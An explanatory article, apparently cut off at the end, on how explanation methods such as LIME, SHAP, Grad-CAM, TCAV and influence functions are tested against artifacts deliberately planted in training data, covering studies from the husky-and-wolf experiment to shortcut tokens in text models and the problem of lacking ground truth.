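# Planted Artifacts and Out-of-Distribution Inputs as Tests of Whether Explanation Methods Find Model Bugs

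## Why explanation methods are tested on faults made for the purpose

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and returns information meant to show a person why the model behaves as it does. For an image classifier, this is often a heat map, which colours each part of a picture by how much it influenced the output. Engineers and scientists use explanation methods mostly for debugging. In this literature, a model bug is a defect in the data, training, weights or input that makes a model predict wrongly or rely on the wrong thing. One common bug is reliance on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Nobody has a list of the bugs in a real model, so researchers usually test explanation methods on bugs they introduce themselves.

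### The husky and the wolf

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin intentionally trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on numerical features from an early layer of Inception, Google's pre-trained image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

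The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a feature it might be using, as judged by a majority of three independent readers, rose from 12 to 25.

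What the students saw in the second round came out of a fairly simple procedure. LIME cuts the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the classifier $f$ on each copy $z$ and then fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results, where the input to $g$ is a list $z'$ of which patches are present. The fit minimises

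$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original picture $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises explanations with too many patches. The explanation consists of the patches with the largest positive weights. These were patches of snow for the husky that the classifier mistook for a wolf.

The effect is large, though Ribeiro and colleagues call the sample small. No separate group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. Before seeing any explanation, 12 of the 27 participants had already thought of the snow, along with other guesses, which suggests that the predictions alone partly revealed the fault. The choice of pictures also helped, because both mistakes in the set of ten pointed to the background, and only someone who already knew the fault could have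 made sure of that. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, raise this as a general problem: many studies show people only inputs that contain the bug, but a practitioner with a large dataset has nobody to make that selection.

Later accounts of the husky experiment tend to leave out that the fault was planted. UCI's *Husky or wolf?* (2017), a university news article about a talk by Singh, says that a student had built a classifier in a few hours that "seemed to work—at first". Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite the experiment as showing that an Inception-V3 model relied on snow, when Inception had only supplied features to a classifier trained on 20 pictures. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find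 Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list it beside a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a fault nobody planted. The husky experiment is evidence that explanations help people recognise a fault that an experimenter built to be recognisable, but nobody used LIME in it to discover something unknown.

### Four families of explanation method

LIME belongs to the largest family, feature attribution. These methods score each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, for its influence on the output. They disagree about what "influence" means:

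- The gradient is the amount by which the class score changes when a pixel changes very slightly, $|\nabla_x F(x)|$. (SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture.)
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input, often an all-black image, to the real one, and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two.
- SHAP treats the features as players in a cooperative game and estimates each player's Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint payoff.
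- LIME, as above, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input.
- Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from the activations of the network's convolutional filters, weighted by how much they affect the class score.

Concept activation methods explain a network in terms of concepts that a person can name. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the usual version, TCAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, with the example of zebras and stripes. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network up to some layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, $v$, represents "striped". The user then checks, for each zebra picture, whether a small step in that direction raises the zebra score $h$, that is, whether $\nabla h \cdot v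 > 0$. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures that pass this check. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The score covers a whole class, whereas a heat map covers one picture, but the user has to think of the concept first.

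Training-point ranking explains a prediction by pointing to training examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a technique from robust statistics that estimates, without retraining, how the model would change if one example counted for slightly more or less. In the form that *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses for text, the score of training example $i$ for a given test input is

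$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_i$$

where $L_i$ is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on the training example, $L_{\text{test}}$ the loss on the test input with the model's own prediction as the label, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score that removal should raise it. If the examples at the top of the ranking all share an odd tag, that is a clue.

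Feature visualisation and feature synthesis don't require a particular input to explain. Feature visualisation adjusts an artificial image until it activates a chosen neuron or class output as strongly as possible, and the user then inspects the result. Synthesis methods more generally construct features that cause a given behaviour, such as a patch that makes the model predict "bullfrog" when pasted into other photographs. The resulting images can be hard to describe, which limits what a person learns from them.

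### The missing answer key

All of these methods return an answer for any model, and it is hard to know whether the answer is right. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues describe a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre has many more cancer cases, and it prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. A model could learn to predict cancer from the timestamp. Someone who suspects this hardly needs an explanation method, because they can compare the model's outputs on the same images with and without the timestamp. Explanation methods are meant for artifacts that nobody anticipated, but in natural data those are unknown by definition, so there is nothing to check the heat map against. If the map doesn't highlight the corner, the method may have missed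 the fault, or the model may be using medical signs.

This is the ground-truth problem, where ground truth means what the experimenter knows the model relies on. Individual hits can be confirmed even on natural data. If a heat map highlights the timestamp, researchers can remove it and see whether the predictions change. But misses cannot be confirmed on natural data, and calculating a success rate requires counting them.

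Some researchers try to get around the problem by checking whether the explanation agrees with human judgement. But a model and a doctor can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, so agreement shows only that the explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. SmoothGrad's maps look cleaner than plain gradient maps, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, nobody has established that a correct map should look clean. In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-Agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) object to the same habit in work on music and sound, where researchers often accept an explanation because it fits their expectations.

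Another approach deletes the features with the highest scores and checks whether the prediction changes. But if either of two features is enough for the prediction, deleting one has no effect, and the test wrongly labels that feature useless. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that the field had no generally agreed way to compare explanation methods.

Experimenters plant a fault in a model so that they know what a correct explanation should show. They add an artifact to the training data, then check that the model has learned it, because a model can ignore an artifact and solve the task properly. According to Idahl and colleagues, every common set-up for measuring whether explanations help with debugging relies on bugs of this sort, which they call decoys. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to the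 "happy" recordings in a dataset of emotional speech. The model's score for recognising happiness (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.761 to 0.943. The model had very probably learned to use the coughs, so the researchers could test whether the explanations pointed to them.

### Where a bug comes from

Not all bugs are spurious signals, and a method that helps with one bug may be useless for another. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort bugs by the stage at which they enter:

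- Data contamination is a defect in the training inputs or their labels. If every bird in the training set appears against blue sky, the model can learn that blue sky means bird.
- Model contamination is a defect in the parameters, for instance when an error in the code resets some of the trained weights to random values.
- Test-time contamination is a defect in the input at the moment of prediction, such as an image that went through different pre-processing from the training images.

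The snow in the husky experiment is an example of data contamination. The classification covers ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and Adebayo and colleagues concede that bugs with several causes may not fit it neatly. It was still useful because their results differed from bug to bug. The heat maps they tested marked a planted background but gave little help with wrong labels.

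The classes also differ in how easy they are to detect. A network with scrambled weights makes wrong predictions, and Idahl and colleagues note that ordinary performance metrics are enough to catch it. A model that relies on a spurious signal can score very well on test data from the same source as its training data, because the signal is there too, so an explanation would be most useful for this kind of bug.

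### Scoring a heat map

Once there is a ground truth, somebody has to measure how close an explanation comes to it. Several studies of heat maps use the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score from image processing for how alike two pictures look. It compares small windows of the two pictures by brightness, contrast and pattern, and averages over the windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

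The $\mu$ are mean pixel values, the $\sigma^2$ are variances, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. Identical images score 1. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) give the usual rule of thumb that 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. They justify it by the low scores of unrelated images, which were below 0.00023 for two images of random noise and below 0.005 for natural images.

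A high SSIM can be a good or bad result, depending on which pictures are compared. When a heat map is compared with a mask of the planted artifact, a high SSIM means that the method marked the right place. When the comparison is between heat maps of the same input from a faulty model and a model trained without the fault, a high SSIM means that the fault left no visible trace in the explanation.

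Random noise seems too low a baseline for comparing heat maps from different models. Two maps of the same photograph may both show its outlines whatever the models have learned, so a moderate similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline that accounts for this. SSIM also measures only how the maps look, so in the 2020 study Adebayo and colleagues added a rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels. The two measures can disagree badly.

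### Location and discovery

A good score against a mask shows that a method can locate a fault in an input that contains it. Discovering what the fault is without being told or shown is much harder.

In an experiment with sheep and cows, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used training data in which an artificial patch identified the sheep, and the classifier learned to look for the patch. If a user has a sheep picture with the patch, a heat map that highlights the patch has located the fault. But the errors happen on sheep without the patch, which the classifier often calls cows. People debugging a model generally start from an error, and a heat map of one of these pictures can't reveal the patch, however it scores the pixels, because the patch isn't there. The experimenters first had to trace the error back to the training images and then draw heat maps for those.

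Some faults also have no location to mark. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", and no selection of image patches can explain that prediction.

The husky study falls between location and discovery. Nobody told the students about the snow, but it was in the pictures they saw, and they only had to name what was in the area LIME had marked. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, make this objection to every method that depends on a dataset. Such a method can only describe how the model handles features already in the user's data, and a user who has those data might do as well by looking at the model's predictions on them. Synthesis methods avoid the objection in principle because they construct the feature from scratch.

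Casper and colleagues also observe that, despite the attention the field has received, there are comparatively few cases in which these tools identified a bug that nobody knew about. Three years later, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods. Results on planted faults can look much better, but there is reason to be wary of the difference, because an experimenter needs a fault that the model is sure to learn. Idahl and colleagues accordingly advise making a decoy either more superficial than the real solution to the task or substantially more predictive, which favours strong, simple signals. Faults that arise from ordinary data collection need not be strong or simple, and there is no record of which inputs to inspect for them. Researchers therefore also need to establish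 whether success on planted faults predicts success on unplanted ones.

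## Visible artifacts planted in the training data

The simplest way to plant a fault is to paste a visible mark into the training images of one class. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, uses a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner of pictures labelled "automobile". A test of this kind has five steps:

1. Choose a mark and a class, and add the mark to some or all of that class's training images.
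2. Train a model on the altered images.
3. Check that the model has learned to use the mark, for instance by comparing its predictions on the same pictures with and without it.
4. Draw heat maps for test images with the explanation methods of interest.
5. Compare the maps with the known position of the mark.

For the last step, the textbook counts how often the brightest point of a map falls inside the square. On marked pictures, it did so in 96% of the saliency maps, which score individual pixels, and in 100% of the Grad-CAM maps. Other studies compare the whole map with a mask, or measure the share of the total score that lies inside the marked area.

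These numbers are reliable only if the third step is sound, and much of the debate about planted artifacts is about that step. If a model uses both the square and the wheels of the car, a correct heat map should mark both, but a test that counts only the square as correct will penalise that map for marking the wheels.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues used the whole background as the planted artifact. They took dogs and birds from two public datasets and placed every bird on a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. They trained a small convolutional network on these pictures, then tested it on skies and bamboo forests without animals. It predicted the animal paired with the background 97% of the time, so it had learned to connect the background with the label.

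They then compared the heat maps of 15 attribution methods with two masks. The strict mask gives the whole background full weight and the animal none. The relaxed mask is the same method's heat map for the empty background, with the area where the animal stands removed. Against the relaxed mask, the average SSIM over 190 images ranged from 0.78 for Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP, to 0.98 for VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of a picture. Against the strict mask, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can identify a spurious background.

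The other two methods scored much lower on the strict mask, with SmoothGrad Squared at 0.063 and VarGrad at 0.075. So the method that scored best on one mask scored nearly the worst on the other. SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad both involve squaring, which tends to leave a few bright spots on a dark map. Such a map probably looks nothing like a mask that is evenly bright across the background.

The relaxed mask has a different weakness because it comes from the method under test. A high score means roughly that the map of the background stays the same when an animal is in front of it, and that the animal gets little weight. An edge detector would keep the background map the same without using the model, and Adebayo and colleagues' comparison with random noise cannot rule this out.

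Zhou and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that using the strict mask assumes the model ignores the animal. They found that a model trained on this dataset could reach high accuracy on the backgrounds alone, but also on the animals alone, so the 97% shows only that the background is enough for the model to succeed. They add that a background with the animal cut out still has a dog-shaped hole. A map that covers everything up to the outline could correctly explain a model that recognises dogs by their silhouette.

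Part of the result holds despite the objection. The model could use the background, and the maps gave weight to the background, which may be enough of a hint for someone looking for a fault.

The test cannot determine the correct amount of weight. One way to learn more is to make the two cues conflict, by placing a dog in front of the sky, and check which cue the prediction matches.

### Objects pasted into scenes

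Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, ask only whether a feature should get more weight in one model than in another, not how much weight it should get. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each combination. They then trained two networks on these 100,000 images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene.

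Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the object gives no information about the scene. When Yang and Kim removed the objects, the accuracy of the scene network rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%, while that of the object network fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing would achieve. A good explanation method should therefore give the object more weight in the object network $f_o$ than in the scene network $f_s$. The difference is the model contrast score:

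$$\mathrm{MCS}=G_c(f_o)-G_c(f_s)$$

$G_c(f)$ is the average attribution of the object's pixels over images that the network classifies correctly. TCAV had the highest contrast, and Grad-CAM was a close second.

In a second experiment, which is closer to a planted artifact, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks and varied how many of the scene classes contained a dog. At one extreme, every bamboo forest had a dog in it and no other scene did. Removing the dog then lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. At the other extreme, every scene had a dog, so the dog was useless as a clue, and removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The scores of TCAV and Grad-CAM closely followed this change in reliance. The other methods' scores changed much less, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive signals, drew the outline of the dog whether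 or not the network relied on it.

Zhou and colleagues' question about the bird-and-dog test applies here too. The scene still predicts the label perfectly, so a network could ignore the dog, and the 78% shows that this network had learned a good deal about bamboo. But Yang and Kim measured the drop on the networks they had trained and compared the explanations with that drop, so their result doesn't depend on the dog being the only cue.

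Zhou and colleagues also criticize the altered test images for being unlike the training data, since a network might fail on them for that reason. This seems to matter little for the pair of object and scene networks. The object network did well on objects against plain grey (93.1%), and the scene network had no background left to use. The problem is more serious for the bamboo forests without dogs, since the network had never seen one in training.

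Yang and Kim also looked for false alarms. They optimised patches to look like a dog but leave the network's outputs almost unchanged. Adding such a patch should hardly affect the attribution of the area it covers. With most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, that attribution changed by more than 10% in over 80% of the images. A user would see a highlighted dog and suspect a fault that the network doesn't have. The plain gradient did well on this measure but poorly on the contrast score, so the ranking of methods depends on which mistake matters more.

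### Forcing the model to use the artifact

Zhou and colleagues' own remedy is to spoil the original labels until a model cannot succeed without the artifact. Take a task with two classes. Each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and gets the opposite label otherwise. A model that recognises the original classes perfectly now agrees with the new labels in a fraction $r$ of cases. If it always answers the opposite, it agrees in a fraction $1-r$. Without further information, its expected accuracy therefore cannot exceed

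$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

The experimenters then add the artifact according to the new labels, for example by putting a watermark on every image whose new label is positive. With $r=0.7$, a model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most 70%. A model that reaches 95% must be using the watermark, though it may also use the original content.

The clearest case is $r=0.5$, where the new labels are coin tosses and nothing in the original picture helps predict them. A model with near-perfect accuracy must get almost all of it from the artifact. The chance of getting at least 95% of 200 test images right by guessing is about $10^{-44}$.

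For some models, a correct heat map highlights pixels outside the watermark. Suppose that positive images have a watermark at the top edge and negative images have one at the bottom. A model can solve the task using only the top edge, by classifying an image as negative if there is no watermark there. For a negative image, a correct map would then highlight the empty strip at the top, although the watermark is at the bottom.

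Zhou and colleagues therefore score the map against the joint effective region, which contains every pixel that any of the manipulations could have changed. Here it covers both edges. The score is the share of the total attribution that falls inside this region $F$,

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $D$ the number of pixels. For a near-perfect model with $r=0.5$, Attr% should be close to 100%, however small the region is. A map of random values would get the region's share of the image.

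In the textbook's white-square example, an empty corner is evidence that the picture is not an automobile. On pictures without the square, the brightest point still fell in that corner in 92% of the Grad-CAM maps and 56% of the saliency maps. A score based only on visible marks would count these maps as mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species. They trained 100 networks from scratch, each on two easily confused species with labels assigned at random and one of five artifacts: a watermark, blurred edges, a darker centre, a vertical stripe with shifted colours, or a vertical stripe with noise. Seventy per cent of the networks reached a test accuracy above 95%, and the researchers used only these to score the maps.

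None of the five attribution methods came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image. That is better than random values, but almost a third of the attribution was still on pixels that could not have helped the network. The maps also showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a method like LIME, which hides parts of the picture, can easily cover a watermark but cannot add a missing one. A user might therefore get a misleading explanation for images that lack the artifact.

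They also followed the networks during training. As accuracy rises above chance, the network must be relying more on the artifact, so Attr% should rise too. It clearly did for SHAP with the watermark, but the trend was weak or noisy for other combinations. SHAP also did better with more visible watermarks. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes a watermark experiment, attributes explanations more generally to a feature's salience rather than to how informative it is for the task.

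When $r$ is above 0.5, the original picture is useful again and there is no single correct score. Zhou and colleagues derive a range from Shapley values, treating the artifact and the original content as two players that share the credit for the accuracy. For a perfect classifier, the artifact's share should be at least $1.5-r$. This minimum is 100% when the labels are random and 50% when they are all intact. Many of the maps fell outside the range, even though it widens as $r$ grows.

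This certainty makes the test less realistic. In the coin-toss case the artifact is the only thing worth learning, whereas a cancer detector that has picked up on a timestamp will usually also have learned something about cancer. The results are best read as the dry run Zhou and colleagues intend. Before using an explanation method on a real model, developers should check that it works on one whose behaviour they have set.

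### Words as artifacts

The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed the articles to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They trained a network with attention, which assigns each word a weight when the network combines the words into a summary of the review. Researchers often present these weights as an explanation. The network got over 97% of the labels right, which it could only do by using the articles. Yet the articles received just 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

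One likely reason is that the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it computes the attention weights, so the word next to an article may carry the article's information. The method still did poorly when training was repeated, averaging 10.3% over 11 runs.

Rationale models, which select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone, did much better, and nearly all picked out the articles almost perfectly. But when Zhou and colleagues made the articles informative in only one half of each review, the models sometimes selected uninformative articles from the other half.

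Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, leave the original task intact. They add synthetic examples amounting to 20% of the original dataset. Each is a real text with special tokens inserted at random positions and a label that depends only on those tokens. In effect, they apply the coin toss to a sixth of the training data. They use three kinds of shortcut:

- With a single token, one special token means label 0 and another means label 1.
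- With a token in context, these tokens count only if a third special token is also present.
- With an ordered pair, both tokens are present and the label depends on which comes first.

Two checks establish that the model uses the shortcut. It must score close to 100% on a test set in which every text contains a shortcut, and a model trained only on the original data must score at chance on the same set. Bastings and colleagues' models averaged more than 99.9%, compared with 50% for the models trained only on the original data. They also tested texts where the shortcut contradicts the original label, a conflict missing from the bird-and-dog test, with very similar results. Accuracy on the original task fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

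An explanation method then ranks the tokens of each text. It is scored by precision, the share of shortcut tokens among the top $k$, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut. The following values are for short film reviews and two kinds of network: BERT, a transformer trained on large amounts of text, and an LSTM, an older design that reads text word by word.

| Method | Network | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
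|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of the vector) | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient (length of the vector) | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

A method's success on the easiest shortcut poorly predicted its success on the others. On long film reviews, gradient times input had perfect precision in the LSTM for the single-token shortcut but only 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut. Success also did not carry over from one network to the other.

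Small implementation choices mattered just as much. The gradient gives a vector for each token, which the user must reduce to one score. Taking the vector's length gave a precision of 0.99 for single-token shortcuts in BERT, while averaging its components gave 0.41 to 0.43. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, working at the same time, found only 12% to 13% of single-token shortcuts in the same film reviews.

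Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table may not mean much. The protocol also requires the developer to decide in advance what kind of shortcut to look for. It can show which method would find that kind, but the word artifacts in natural datasets may be of a different kind.

### Models that combine several cues

The drop from one token to two suggests that explanations get worse when a model combines cues. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested this with images simple enough to control completely. Each is a black 64-by-64-pixel image that may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, all white and randomly placed, which gives 12 combinations of objects.

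A rule determines the labels. Under a simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Under one of the complex rules, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if it is not. After training, Kim and colleagues test the network on new images of each combination. Some combinations differ in only one object, so the researchers can confirm which objects the prediction depends on. The bird-and-dog test lacked this check, and either cue was enough to predict the label.

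They calculate the share of attribution on the relevant objects, much like Attr%, and count more than 0.5 as a success. Under the two simple rules, most methods passed on average, except the gradient, SmoothGrad and two methods that modify how the gradient passes back through the network. Even under these rules, scores fell when the picture contained irrelevant objects, although the network's rule hadn't changed.

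Average scores were mostly below 0.5 under the five complex rules. Only one method succeeded on every combination for a complex rule, and it did so for just one of the five. The maps often put more weight on irrelevant objects than on relevant ones. The pattern was the same with other network designs and training methods.

Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, produced maps that highlighted essentially every object under every rule. When Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) presented the work at a conference, they showed the maps of four models and asked which models relied only on the letter. Two did, but the maps offer little help in identifying them.

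The black background probably made the test easier for some methods. If Integrated Gradients starts from an all-black image, it multiplies the score of every black pixel by zero, so all the attribution goes to the white objects. Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Each method's lowest scores fell further, and all were far below 0.5 even under the simple rules.

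Kim and colleagues regard their scores as a rough upper limit on what the methods would achieve on real tasks. Yang and Kim similarly argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a hard one. This is plausible, since both changes towards realism made the scores worse, but it is an extrapolation from tests with boxes and letters. Passing an easy test also doesn't show that a method will work on real tasks.

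*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) applies this approach to Grad-CAM and related methods. The researchers place small circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, partly because these methods produce coarse maps that capture small objects poorly. They avoid using object outlines in natural photographs as ground truth because a classifier may recognise a bird partly by its background. The strict mask failed for the same reason.

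### Newer methods and designs

Several later studies vary the model's reliance on the artifact and test whether the explanation changes with it. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, train a network to give a chosen label to any image with a white square in the corner, and save copies of it during training. For each copy, they record the network's confidence in the chosen label and how much of the square is among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. An explanation method's score is the correlation between the two.

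In one example, the plain gradient reached 0.979 and LIME 0.607. He and colleagues then kept the network fixed and revealed the square bit by bit. In one example, the gradient's correlation was −0.880, while that of Integrated Gradients was 0.948. Integrated Gradients was among the most reliable methods across all their image tests. However, correlation ignores the amount of attribution, so a method can follow the trend perfectly and still place most of its attribution elsewhere.

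Two newer studies vary how many training images carry the artifact. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* increases the share of sheep pictures with a red square. As the classifier's accuracy on sheep without the square fell, the attribution to the square in the training images rose, as it should. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trains 11 classifiers, each with a coloured block added to a different share of the training images, from 0% to 100%. Each class has its own block colour. The researchers check whether the attribution to real concepts falls as the classifiers rely more on the block.

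Concept-based methods have had mixed results on planted artifacts. *ICON decomposition* (2026) inserted a timestamp and the view through a microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions. One test checked whether a network relied on the timestamp, although none of its training images had contained one. The test images did contain timestamps, often together with the lens view, which the network had learned to use. Concept activation vectors flagged artifacts that the network had never learned, whereas the paper's new method gave them almost no importance. A test that only plants artifacts and counts how many a method finds can easily miss such false alarms.

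Some artifacts have no specific location in the image. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) tests one such artifact, altered brightness in chest X-rays. The researchers grouped images that the network processes similarly, which clearly revealed the affected images. They also searched for neurons with unusual roles, but this didn't find the artifact.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) makes heat maps easier to use when the artifact is rare or appears in different places. It divides each image into meaningful segments, such as objects, and tabulates the average attribution of each segment, so a user can look for suspicious segments across many images at once. The researchers report that this revealed shortcuts in a synthetic dataset based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and in a second dataset, even when few images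 contained them.

Vision transformers process a picture as a sequence of small patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) proposes detecting spurious signals from the influence of individual patches. Its evaluation uses outlines of the main object to decide which patches should matter. The researchers acknowledge that they have not validated their scores against known spurious correlations, so the method has not yet undergone the kind of test that Zhou and colleagues recommend before anyone relies on it.

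## Faint artifacts and artifacts the user does not know about

All these experimenters planted the artifact themselves, so they knew which test images to choose and where on the heat map to look. An engineer who checks somebody else's model knows neither. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study around this difference. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and has no idea that it relies on a hospital's tag.

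She could discover this from heat maps by drawing the map of an X-ray that has a tag and noticing that the tag is bright. This works only if she happens to pick such an X-ray and asks for the map of the class that the tag predicts, since a network scores each class separately. She could also look at X-rays without a tag and notice something odd about their maps. The other explanation methods also depend on luck. TCAV can reveal the tag only if somebody thinks of testing the concept "hospital tag", and a ranking of training images can point to the tag only if the test image has one too. A tester who already knows the artifact makes all of these choices correctly without having to think about them.

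### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age groups by the state of the bones, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and dog photographs into ten breeds. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: the hospital tag "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. They call the blur "non-visible", though "easy to overlook" is more accurate.

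To check that a network had learned the signal, they defined a spurious score. Let $x\oplus c$ be the image $x$ with the signal $c$ added, and let $j$ be the class that the signal marks. The score of a network $f$ is

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f)=P\bigl(f(x\oplus c)=j \mid f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

The score is the fraction of images whose prediction switches to $j$ when the signal is added, among images without the signal that the network assigns to another class. Adebayo and colleagues call a network spurious if the score is above 0.85, and normal if the score is below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

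This is a stricter check than testing the network on empty backgrounds, as in the bird-and-dog study, because the signal has to outweigh the rest of the picture. However, the thresholds exclude every network that relies on the signal moderately, and faults from ordinary data collection may well produce moderate reliance.

The study then compares explanations. Write $E(f,x)$ for the explanation of network $f$ on input $x$, with $f_s$ for a spurious network, $f_n$ for a normal one, $x_s$ for an image with the signal and $x_n$ for one without. $S$ is a similarity score, which for heat maps is SSIM, and $m$ is a mask of the signal's position. There are three measures and one variant:

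- The known-signal measure, $S(E(f_s,x_s),\,m)$, shows how closely the spurious network's map matches the mask when the image contains the signal. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure, $S(E(f_s,x_n),\,E(f_n,x_n))$, compares the two networks' maps of an image without the signal. This is the situation of someone who doesn't know the signal. If the score is high, the maps look alike, and nothing in them can warn the user.
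- The false-alarm measure, $S(E(f_n,x_s),\,E(f_s,x_s))$, compares the two networks' maps of an image with the signal. If the score is high, the normal network looks as suspicious as the spurious one.
- A variant of the false-alarm measure, $S(E(f_n,x_s),\,m)$, compares the normal network's map directly with the mask. Here too, a high score is bad.

Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind from different random seeds and averaged the results. These are the values for the bone-age task:

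| Method | Known signal (tag) | Known signal (blur) | Cause for concern (tag) | False alarm (tag) | False alarm against mask (tag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

When the tester knew about the tag, the maps marked it fairly well. The known-signal scores were 0.47 to 0.76 for knees and 0.71 to 0.88 for dogs, and the results for the stripe were similar. None of the methods marked the blur reliably; their scores were between 0.13 and 0.35 across all three tasks.

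### Whether faintness is the problem

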